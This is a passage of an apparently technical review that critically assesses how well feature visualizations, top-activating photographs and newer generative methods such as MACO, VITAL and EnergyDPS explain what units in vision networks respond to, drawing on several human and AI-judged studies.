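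To measure simplicity, they started from each unit's 20 most activating photographs, ran gradient ascent for 512 steps, and recorded the angle between the gradients at successive steps. A linear unit has the same gradient everywhere, so the angle would always be zero. Larger angles mean that the unit is less linear along the path.

Over about the first two steps of the path, smaller angles went with higher human scores (Spearman's r = −0.36, p = .001). Over the whole path, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.13, p = .23). The researchers also measured how far the path was from a straight line between the starting photograph and the final image, but this global measure did not correlate with the scores (r = 0.02, p = .86).

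They call this "very preliminary evidence", which seems right. The result depends on which part of the path they measured, so a p-value for one of several possible choices overstates the evidence. Even if the correlation of −0.36 is accurate, it leaves most of the variation between units unexplained.

The connection to the theorems is also loose, because even a linear function with many inputs, such as an affine one, isn't determined by its extremes. A better explanation for the result might be that the first steps towards the synthetic image stay close to photographs. If the gradient is stable there, people may also learn something about differences between photographs from the changes made in those steps. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training networks to be more linear and checking whether people then interpret them better, which would be a much more direct test.

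### How much the extremes explain for typical neurons

A study of the visual cortex gives a rough idea of how much a unit's extremes can explain in practice. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded neurons in macaques and trained networks to predict their responses. For area V4, they attached a separate output for each neuron to a ResNet-50 that resists adversarial examples, and kept the 205 neurons it predicted best.

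They used DreamSim, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, to measure how similar each of about 200,000 realistic images was to the image that activated the neuron most and to the image that activated it least. Then they fitted a linear formula that predicts the neuron's modelled response from these two similarities.

| Neurons in V4 | Variance explained by the extremes | Variance explained by random images |
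|---|---:|---:|
| Graded response to most images | 23% | 4% |
| Strong response to only a few images | 13% | 2% |

The extremes are far more informative than random images, contrary to what one might expect from the worst case. Both extremes mattered for neurons with graded responses, but for the others, replacing the least activating image with a random one made little difference. This is some support for also showing people weakly activating images, at least for units with graded responses.

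More than three quarters of the variance remains unexplained even for the graded neurons. Karantzas and colleagues also fitted the formula to each neuron's responses. Someone who sees only the two images has to guess how much weight to give each similarity. But two similarity scores are a crude summary of an image, and a person might notice more. The extremes in this analysis were realistic images from the collection, so the figures don't measure how well synthetic ones would work.

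### Guarantees from random samples

Despite the impossibility theorems, a viewer who doesn't know a unit's structure can still get guarantees about its behaviour by testing her predictions on a random sample of inputs. These guarantees apply to the average input rather than to every input.

Yan and colleagues derive such guarantees for explanations that match a unit to a named concept. They treat the unit as either active or inactive and measure how often this agrees with the presence of the concept. With n randomly sampled images and a list of C concepts, the measured agreement for every concept is within

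√(ln(2C/δ) / (2n))

of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points. The unit can be any function at all.

A precise measurement of how often a unit and a concept agree may not show whether the unit's activity indicates the concept. In one simulation, a unit is active for 5% of images and a rare concept appears in 0.1%. The two agree on about 95% of images, mainly because the unit is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent, but only 1.8% of the images that activate the unit contain the concept.

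The same reasoning applies to predictions based on a feature visualization. Suppose a viewer uses a synthetic image to write a rule for which photographs will activate the unit, then tests the rule on 1,000 random photographs. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy will be within about 4 percentage points of the rule's true accuracy. This guarantee comes from the test, so it would be just as good if she had invented the rule without seeing the image.

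Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* about methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. They prove that a popular group of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a network's behaviour. They also find that, for a specific enough question, running the network on many inputs can work better than many of these more complex methods.

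Sampling is also limited, because its guarantee applies only to images like those in the sample. If a unit responds to a symbol that appears in one photograph out of a million, a test on 1,000 photographs will almost certainly miss it. A search for the maximum might find the symbol, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

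## Are strongly activating photographs a safer guide?

Natural exemplars are not a safe guide to what a unit responds to. They can't separate a cause from whatever usually appears with it, and they depend on which photographs the dataset contains. Someone who alters a network can manipulate its natural exemplars too. They do have two advantages over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues found that people do better with natural exemplars on the prediction task, and natural exemplars automatically pass the layer-by-layer check of Geirhos and colleagues.

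### One neuron, three meanings

The best-known demonstration of this dependence involves text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron's activation, found the sentences that activated it most, and looked for what those sentences had in common.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, some described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of the neuron.

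To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four datasets. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not how its sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most, compared with 14% of random sets. The patterns changed from dataset to dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

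The researchers also tried random directions, which are sums of the 768 numbers with random weights. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions. A random direction has no special role in the network, so a clear pattern in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that it stands for a concept. Image networks may differ somewhat. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in Inception-V1 often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do.

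Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activations, so a simple classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. Sentences like the one that ranks first in a direction will probably rank close behind it, so the top ten will look alike even if the direction means nothing. The third source is the annotators, one of whom found 23 patterns in 40 sets while another found 40 in 25.

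Some neurons did have a consistent meaning. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose through five levels. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. Most of these relationships were therefore real but held only for certain kinds of text.

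### Do photographs have the same problem?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a network that recognizes scenes. They used NetDissect, a method that names each neuron after the labelled concept that best overlaps with the areas where the neuron is most active. They named 123 neurons with each of two collections of labelled photographs, and 60 received very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

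Probably neither name fits neuron 239. Its overlap scores were 0.07 for pool tables and 0.17 for horses, where 1 would be a perfect match. It is less likely that the neuron responds to both, because horses should then also have scored well in the collection that produced "pool table". When two collections produced different names, the concept from one usually fell below the method's threshold in the other. A person looking at the photographs might have noticed how poorly both names matched, so the experiment is better evidence about automatic labels than about natural exemplars in general.

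Checking a feature's top photographs in a different dataset can also expose a mistaken interpretation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a sparse autoencoder feature in CLIP that responds to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach. They then searched another network, DINOv2, for a similar feature and found one that was active on the same pictures. But its top photographs in ImageNet showed lamps, so they concluded that it did not reliably detect Brazilian symbols.

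Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset similar to the one the network was trained on. Photographs like the training data show how a unit behaves in normal use, and other datasets show whether the interpretation holds elsewhere. Synthetic images have an advantage in testing whether it holds elsewhere, because they don't depend on a dataset.

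### Units that respond to something missing

Even with a perfect dataset, the photographs that activate a unit most strongly show only part of its behavior. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's predictions from natural exemplars became much worse with slightly less extreme photographs. The photographs that activate a unit least can matter too, because some units respond more strongly when a particular thing is absent.

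Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers its activation:

a(x with the concept) < a(x without it).

In one experiment, a small network was trained to decide whether a picture contained a green pixel. One of its two outputs was positive when there was no green pixel and negative when there was one. The patches that activated this output most contained pixels of other colours, so they didn't show that the output depended on green. Activation maximization has the same problem, since the best image for this output lacks green. The patches that activated the output least did contain green.

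Hesse and colleagues then tested larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the average activation afterwards.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
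| from the most activating images | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| from the least activating images | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, pasting the least activating patches into the photograph removed most of the activation, even though the original subject was still largely visible. Random patches had little effect, so pasting alone doesn't explain the drop. The drop was much smaller in the transformer.

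Some of these absences seem to help the network tell similar classes apart. In a ResNet-50, channels that responded to features of one dog breed were often suppressed by features of a related breed. A person who saw only the top photographs would see what activates such a channel but not what suppresses it. This is a better reason to show people weakly activating images than their usefulness for guessing by elimination.

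### Units with several meanings

Polysemantic units are a problem for both photographs and feature visualizations. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Running activation maximization once produces one image, which may show only one of these or combine parts of both. A viewer can't easily tell such a combination from one strange object.

A small set of photographs can also miss some of what a unit responds to. Suppose that 90% of the photographs that strongly activate a unit show cats and 10% show cars. If we draw nine of them at random, the probability that all nine show cats is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If we instead choose the nine that activate the unit most, there may be no cars among them if cars activate it slightly less than cats do.

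*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives some evidence that this happens. It used an AI model to judge from a neuron's top photographs whether the neuron had a single meaning. When the model was given more photographs, it judged fewer neurons to have one. Some of this decline may occur only because a larger set is more likely to include an odd photograph that obscures an otherwise clear pattern.

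Looking at more strongly activating photographs doesn't correct every mistaken explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* distinguishes explanations that are too specific from ones that are too generic. "Cats" is too specific for unit 55, and looking further down the list of photographs should eventually turn up the cars. "Water" is too generic for a unit that detects boat hulls, because most pictures of water don't activate it. Every extra photograph of a boat at sea will seem to confirm this mistake, and correcting it requires photographs of water that leave the unit inactive.

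### Making several synthetic images

The simplest way to get more than one synthetic image is to optimize several together and reward them for being different. For each image a, *Feature Visualization* calculates a table G_a that records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds in the same places. It then adds the term

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

to the usual objective. The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions, so C is higher when the images contain different combinations of patterns.

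This worked for unit 55, where the images showed cats, foxes and cars. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to balls, the method produced several types of ball but did not cleanly separate soccer balls, golf balls and tennis balls. The term rewards any difference between images, even if it doesn't match a difference between the things that activate the unit.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used photographs to choose the starting image for each optimization. For a class such as "bell pepper", they took about 1,300 training photographs and recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each. They reduced these activations to two numbers per photograph and grouped the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started the optimization from this blurred average instead of random noise.

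The images for "bell pepper" showed red, yellow and green peppers separately. Those for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier and a storefront, which a single image would probably have jumbled together. For hidden units, the same procedure was applied to the 1,000 validation photographs that activated the unit most.

The optimization often changed the starting images a great deal rather than just repeating them. When it started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it produced a whole one. The network may not have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may have been so common in training that they led the search toward them. For one hidden unit, searches that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both produced what looked like a yellow dog.

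The method also could not always show whether a unit is polysemantic. The image for one hidden unit combined a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so it may respond to "something underwater". The clusters may have been too coarse to separate the animals from the divers, or the unit may represent the broader idea. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried two other visualization methods but could not determine which explanation was right.

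The method also requires choosing the number of clusters by hand. Because its starting points come from photographs, it is unlikely to reveal a meaning that the dataset doesn't contain, so it loses some of the independence from datasets that synthetic images otherwise have.

### Looking at more of the range, or at different units

Other methods keep the photographs but use more of them. *DUNE* (2026) collects a large set of the image regions that most activate a unit and tries to separate the concepts among them. It uses regions instead of whole pictures because different parts of one photograph may activate the unit for different reasons. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a method that divides a unit's activation range into five parts and explains each one separately. This would suit units like CLIP's East Africa unit, which responds to different things at different activation levels.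 The paper also describes a method that expresses a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

A more radical solution is to explain sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, as Gorton did with the double curve detector. But researchers usually interpret these features from their top photographs too, so the problems with datasets and coincidences remain. Bolukbasi found that even random directions can have top examples that look coherent.

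One advantage of features is that researchers can change them and observe the effect on the network's output. Stevens and colleagues set a feature to a new value, convert the altered list of features back into activations, and let the network continue from there. The autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, so they add back the difference. Otherwise, the autoencoder's error might change the output. In one experiment, they altered features for bird markings, and the predicted species changed as expected. This shows that the features affect the prediction, but it is weaker evidence about what they represent, because several different markings could have the same effect.

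### Testing the kinds of evidence together

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tried to make the meaning of a feature visible by turning altered activations back into a picture. They worked with two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which divide a picture into small patches and calculate a list of activations h for each one. If z is the value of a feature in a patch and w is the direction that the feature contributes to the activations, the altered list is

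h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 strengthens it. A separate network then reconstructs the picture from the altered activations.

In one example, the photographs that most strongly activated a feature showed birds with pale tail feathers. It was unclear from these whether the feature depended on the tail's colour, its position, or whether the bird was flying. Strengthening the feature in the reconstructions turned the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature depended on colour.

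They tested such evidence on four collections of photographs: two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet. For each collection and network, they randomly selected 1,000 features from those that met certain conditions, such as being active mainly on the subject and not the background. They chose five pairs of photographs per feature. The two photographs in a pair were similar overall but activated the feature very differently, which made it harder to succeed by matching general appearance. They gave the evidence to an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which had to pick the photograph that activated the feature more, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The table gives its accuracy in percent for ImageNet and for NABirds, one of the bird collections.

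| Evidence | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| description in words | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| top photographs | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| top photographs and reconstructions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| top and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| all three kinds of image | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

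Top photographs alone gave a rather poor score of 66.3% on birds. Under the guessing model used for the prediction task, this means the judge knew the answer in about a third of cases. Adding weakly activating photographs raised the score by 6.7 points, and adding reconstructions as well raised it by another 1.8 points.

Adding reconstructions to the two kinds of photograph raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of network and collection, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, each score has a margin of error of at least 1.2 points, so the consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single gain. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. That drop could be due to chance, but adding reconstructions to the top photographs alone lowered accuracy there by 3.3 points. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are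 broader, which makes the right photograph easier to identify. This could explain why reconstructions didn't help on ImageNet, but it doesn't explain the 3.3-point drop.

The reconstructions are also imperfect evidence about the feature, because a visible change in the picture may not have the intended effect on it. When Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the network, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

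In a smaller test with 200 features, the judge received only a one-sentence description that an AI model had written from the images. The judge's accuracy was 67.3% when the description was based on both kinds of photograph and 67.1% when it was also based on reconstructions. Apparently, either the information the reconstructions added was hard to put into words, or the judge had benefited from comparing pictures directly. The experiments don't show how well people would do with the same evidence.

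### Which evidence complements which

Strongly and weakly activating photographs are the best-supported combination. Adding weakly activating images helped the AI judge in all eight of Gu and colleagues' comparisons and helped people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. These images can reveal when a unit encodes the absence of something. If they resemble the strongly activating photographs closely enough, they can also rule out features that those photographs share only by coincidence.

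Olah and colleagues combine photographs with synthetic images, but the case for doing so is more theoretical. Each covers a weakness of the other, yet the combination gave people no further advantage in the 2021 experiment with partly covered photographs. Using both may be most useful when they disagree. For example, a researcher could test the supposed baseball detector, whose synthetic image showed stripes, on striped cloth and on a plain white ball.

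## Do newer methods give more trustworthy images?

Most experiments on feature visualizations used the procedure that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017, so some of the failures may be specific to it. Several newer methods are designed to make the images look more like photographs. People find these images easier to read, but there is much less evidence that the images help them better understand what a unit responds to.

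### Keeping the frequencies of photographs

A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude that measures its strength. Fel and colleagues averaged these magnitudes across images that the standard method made for the output units of a vision transformer. High frequencies carried far more energy in these images than in ImageNet photographs. Images made for older networks such as VGG did not have this excess.

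Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average in natural images and searches only over the phases:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r exp(iφ))))].

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes and φ for the phases. F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and E averages over random transformations τ. MACO needs only two transformations, which add noise and crop the image. It has no penalty, so there is no λ to choose. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so optimizing phase alone can still produce recognizable objects.

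The constraint also rules out some accurate images. An image filled with evenly spaced stripes has nearly all its energy in a few frequencies, so MACO can't produce it even if a unit responds to exactly that pattern. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from natural frequencies to be informative, for example when a network relies on a spurious feature. They also found a conflict between realism and activation, since leaving out the cropping and the noise more than doubled the class score but made the images less like photographs.

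In their test with partly covered photographs, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no images. The factor was 2.0 when a mask faded out the areas that had mattered least during the search, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. Standard images multiplied the odds by only about 1.3. Someone who is right 60% of the time without images would be right 79% of the time with unmasked MACO images and 75% of the time with masked ones.

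This is the best evidence that a newer method helps people predict a network's behaviour, but it covers only the output units for 19 classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot. A participant who recognized broccoli in the synthetic image could often answer by choosing the copy in which the broccoli was still visible. The study may therefore show mainly that people can tell which class a MACO image depicts. Participants shown only the word "broccoli" might have done just as well, but hidden units have no class names that could be used this way.

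### Copying the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of about 50 reference pictures. It does not maximize any activation. The references are random training photographs of the class for an output unit, and for a hidden unit they are the small patches of photographs that activate it most.

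To compare the distributions in a channel, the computer sorts both sets of activations and calculates

L = (1/n) Σ (z₍ᵢ₎ − z′₍ᵢ₎)²,

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest activation for the synthetic image and z′₍ᵢ₎ is the average i-th lowest activation for the references. Suppose a channel with four positions responds to dog faces, and its sorted activations for the references are 0, 0, 0 and 6. A synthetic image with three dog faces gives 0, 6, 6 and 6, so L = (36 + 36)/4 = 18. An image with one face gives L = 0, wherever the face is. This is how VITAL discourages the repeated patterns that are common in other feature visualizations. For hidden units, it also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the unit, so that irrelevant backgrounds count for less.

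A VITAL image is therefore more like a composite of example photographs than separate evidence, and it depends on which photographs are used. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding 20 pictures from other classes to the references for a ResNet-50. CLIP, which they used as an independent check, then recognized the intended class in 47% of the images, down from 67%. The ResNet-50 still recognized it in 99.9%. Checking whether a network recognizes its own visualization is therefore a poor way to detect badly chosen references.

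With clean references, CLIP recognized VITAL's images almost as often as photographs (67% against 69%), but it recognized only 13% of the MACO images. That low score may partly reflect the settings, because when Fel and colleagues made MACO images for a similar network, six other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of them. Görgün and colleagues found MACO images easier to read at 1,024 pixels a side than at 224, but the ResNet-50 recognized only 2% of the larger images, compared with 29% of the smaller ones.

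Their user study had 58 participants and three parts. Participants first rated, from 1 to 5, how well images for output units matched the class name. They then rated how well images for ten hidden units matched the photograph patches that activate those units most. Finally, they described images for output units in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL did best in all three parts.

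The second part favours VITAL because the method fits its images to patches of this kind. The last part is fairer, since participants had no hint of the answer. Like the MACO study, though, it measures whether people recognize the class.

Görgün and colleagues ran the test with partly covered photographs on hidden units. The 42 participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with standard images. That is 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL's lead over MACO is only eight answers and could be due to chance.

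### Searching for a prompt

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, as it learned to do from a large collection of pictures. Many diffusion models accept a text prompt that says what to draw. Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, use this to explain units. As Zhou, Luo and colleagues explain in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), both search for the prompt c whose images activate the unit most on average:

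c* = arg max E[a(x)], with x drawn from p(x | c).

DiffExplainer adjusts lists of numbers that take the place of words in the prompt, while DEXTER chooses actual words.

In either case, the search can reach only images that some prompt describes. This is a mild restriction for an output unit, because its class has a name, but a hidden unit may respond to a particular texture or arrangement of edges that no prompt describes. Zhou and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested DEXTER on just one feature of a sparse autoencoder. It reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods. DiffExplainer reached high activations, but its images often seemed to show something different from the photographs that most activate the feature.

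### A distribution instead of one image

Zhou and colleagues propose to explain a unit by a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images. They look for a distribution q under which the average activation is at least some level m, and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

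which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly q favours high activations and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for 90% of natural images, 2 for 9% and 5 for 1%. With β = 1, the weights are 0.90, 0.09e² ≈ 0.67 and 0.01e⁵ ≈ 1.48. Dividing by their total gives shares of about 29.5%, 21.8% and 48.7%. The strongly activating images now have the largest share, but the moderately activating ones still have a substantial share. As β grows toward infinity, the share of the images with the highest activation approaches 100%.

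Zhou and colleagues use this framework to criticize the older methods. An ordinary feature visualization maximizes a(x) − λR(x), so it finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The regularizer takes the place of p, but it may describe natural images poorly. The peak can also differ greatly from a typical sample, as with the gray square in Huszár's example. A slightly imperfect search doesn't solve this problem, because it still ends near the peak.

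They criticize using a cut-off to select photographs. If a researcher collects photographs with activations above m, most will be only just above m, because higher activations are rarer. A small change in m can then replace many of the photographs. They compared the two approaches in a two-dimensional example, with the same average activation for both. At the highest level they tried, a small increase in the target changed the cut-off distribution nearly twice as much as the tilted one, and the cut-off distribution was also further from p.

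This argument counts more against cut-offs than against photographs. A researcher can approximate q without a generator by sampling photographs with probabilities proportional to exp(βa(x)). Zhou and colleagues reply that when β is large, the same few photographs keep coming up. A generator is therefore most useful at activation levels that few photographs reach.

### Sampling with a diffusion model

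To draw new images from q, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model without a prompt, in a procedure they call EnergyDPS. At each step, the model has a partly noisy image xₜ and an estimate x̂ of the finished picture. EnergyDPS takes the image that the diffusion model would produce next, x′ₜ₋₁, and shifts it towards a higher activation:

xₜ₋₁ = x′ₜ₋₁ + ζβ ∂a(x̂)/∂xₜ,

where ζ is a step size.

A sampler of this general kind would provably draw from q exactly if it made a certain correction at every step. Nobody can calculate that correction in practice, so EnergyDPS uses the gradient at the estimated picture. Once the activation passes a set limit, EnergyDPS also stops raising it. The images therefore come from q only approximately, and the proof doesn't guarantee how close the approximation is.

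The images also depend on what the diffusion model learned. Stronger guidance moves the samples steadily away from what the model would generate without it, so the images are not a random selection of natural-looking pictures at every activation level.

### Ratings by four people and two AI models

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 features from a convolutional network in the DINOv3 family. They extracted the features with a variant of a sparse autoencoder and tuned each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the top four ImageNet photographs did. This made the comparison fairer, because a method could not do well by producing attractive images that left the feature inactive.

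Raters saw four images at a time without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
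| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average. The human scores in the main results are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these match the averages for only the first three people. The averages for all four people are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, respectively. EnergyDPS stays clearly ahead, while MACO moves from last place to second.

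Four raters are too few to say how large EnergyDPS's advantage is. It led MACO by 0.13 points for the first rater and by 2.55 for the third, who gave MACO nearly the lowest possible score throughout. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods. However, raters can agree on a wrong description, and these features have no known correct label to check the descriptions against.

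Zhou and colleagues also used two programs that score image quality, but one of their control experiments shows that such scores reveal little about a feature. They replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on photographs of faces. Its images scored worse than the original model's but better than MACO's on both measures (0.48 against 0.42, and 6.7 against 4.5). Probably few of the 100 features had anything to do with faces, so a model trained on the wrong subject can evidently outscore MACO just by producing cleaner images.

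### Realistic images can show things the unit ignores

Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the images activate the unit strongly. But people who look at the images want to know which of the things they see are responsible for the activation, and a faithful image can still mislead them about that.

The formula for q makes this problem unavoidable, even with a perfect sampler. If two images x and x′ have the same activation, then

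q(x)/q(x′) = p(x)/p(x′).

q changes how common each activation level is but keeps the natural mix of images at each level. Suppose a unit responds only to boat hulls, and 95% of natural images with hulls also show water. Then 95% of the samples with hulls will show water too. The chance that four such samples all show water is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and someone who sees them could easily conclude that the unit detects water. The image of a cow on grass is misleading for the same reason.

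Because EnergyDPS makes its images natural, it loses the main advantage of gradient ascent from noise, where nothing favors adding water around a hull. It also shares a weakness of natural exemplars. A large set of samples would help somewhat, because one in twenty would show a hull on dry land with an equally high activation.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS by both a feature's activation and CLIP's score for how well the picture matched a prompt about a great white shark. They compared four samples with similar activations, between 16.1 and 17.7, and found that the subject of the picture changed completely as the match with the prompt increased. They presented this as a warning against adding other goals to the search. It also means that a high activation doesn't confirm that the feature responds to the most obvious thing in a picture. A diffusion model's own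 biases could have a similar effect, but there would be no written prompt to identify as the cause.

Zhou and colleagues accept that their method may favour natural-looking explanations and miss things that matter to the network but don't look natural. VITAL should have the same weakness, since it can't easily show a pattern that is absent from its reference photographs.

Sampling at different activation levels provides information that a single maximum can't. For one feature, samples with low activations mostly showed green surfaces and white lines, as on a tennis court, often without a visible ball. Samples with the highest activations always included a tennis ball, and their backgrounds varied more. The feature may therefore respond weakly to courts and strongly to balls. Photographs of empty courts, and of tennis balls in other places, would be a simple test.

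### Do networks treat generated images as photographs?

*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, August 2026) gives some reason to doubt that even images from a good generator would pass the layer-by-layer check of Geirhos and colleagues. The researchers compared 793 photographs of scenes with two generated versions of each. They made one version from a text prompt that named the scene and the objects in it, and the other by having a diffusion model rework the photograph. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of an Inception V3 network.

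On average, 42 of the 64 neurons responded more weakly to the images made from text than to the photographs, and 53 responded more weakly to the reworked photographs. These counts include very small differences. For each image, the researchers also counted the neurons that reached at least 80% of their highest activation on any photograph. When a photograph and its generated version had different counts, the photograph's was higher in 60% of cases for images made from text and in 68% for reworked photographs.

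Another of their results is weaker evidence, though it looks more dramatic. Sen Sarma and colleagues selected the neurons that were strongly active for a photograph and checked the same neurons for its generated version. The photographs had an average of 0.80 such neurons. The average number still strongly active for the generated version was only 0.06 or 0.16, depending on how they generated it. But a neuron selected for an unusually high activation on one picture will usually have a lower activation on the next. A second photograph of the same kind of scene would probably also show a drop, so the comparison needs that control.

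Image quality could also explain part of the difference, because the reworked photographs were sometimes visibly distorted. Mild blurring and JPEG compression of real photographs did not reproduce the full pattern, though stronger blurring had more effect.

None of these images came from a search for high activations, so the study is only indirect evidence about feature visualizations. But it suggests that a picture can look realistic and contain the right objects without activating a network as a photograph would. Developers of generator-based methods would therefore have to run the check on their images rather than assume they pass.

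### The comparisons so far

The four human studies of these methods gave people different tasks, and none tested whether the new images are more useful than natural exemplars.

| Study | Task | Newer methods tested | Raters or participants | Group without images? |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Fel and colleagues | predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph | MACO | 174 people | yes |
| Görgün and colleagues, first study | rating and describing images | VITAL, MACO | 58 people | no |
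| Görgün and colleagues, second study | predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph | VITAL, MACO | 42 people | none reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | rating and describing images | EnergyDPS, MACO, DiffExplainer | 4 people, 2 AI models | no |

In Görgün and colleagues' first study, people saw natural exemplars only as a standard for rating the synthetic images. Zhou and colleagues included top photographs in their figures and used them to set the activation level, but their raters did not score the photographs. Nobody in these studies used EnergyDPS or DiffExplainer images to predict anything.

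The most useful next experiment would repeat the test with partly covered photographs on hidden units, with one group for each new method, one for natural exemplars and one without images. If a new method only matched natural exemplars, there would be little reason to prefer it for predicting responses to photographs, especially since VITAL and EnergyDPS already use photographs to make their images.

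A test of faithfulness also needs units whose behaviour researchers know in advance. Nguyen and colleagues made such units in 2016 by training networks on pictures with shuffled pieces or swapped colours, and their generator's images reflected the changes. Researchers could test EnergyDPS the same way, using a diffusion model trained only on ordinary photographs. If it produced an intact bird for a unit trained on shuffled pieces of birds, the realistic image would hide what the unit had learned.
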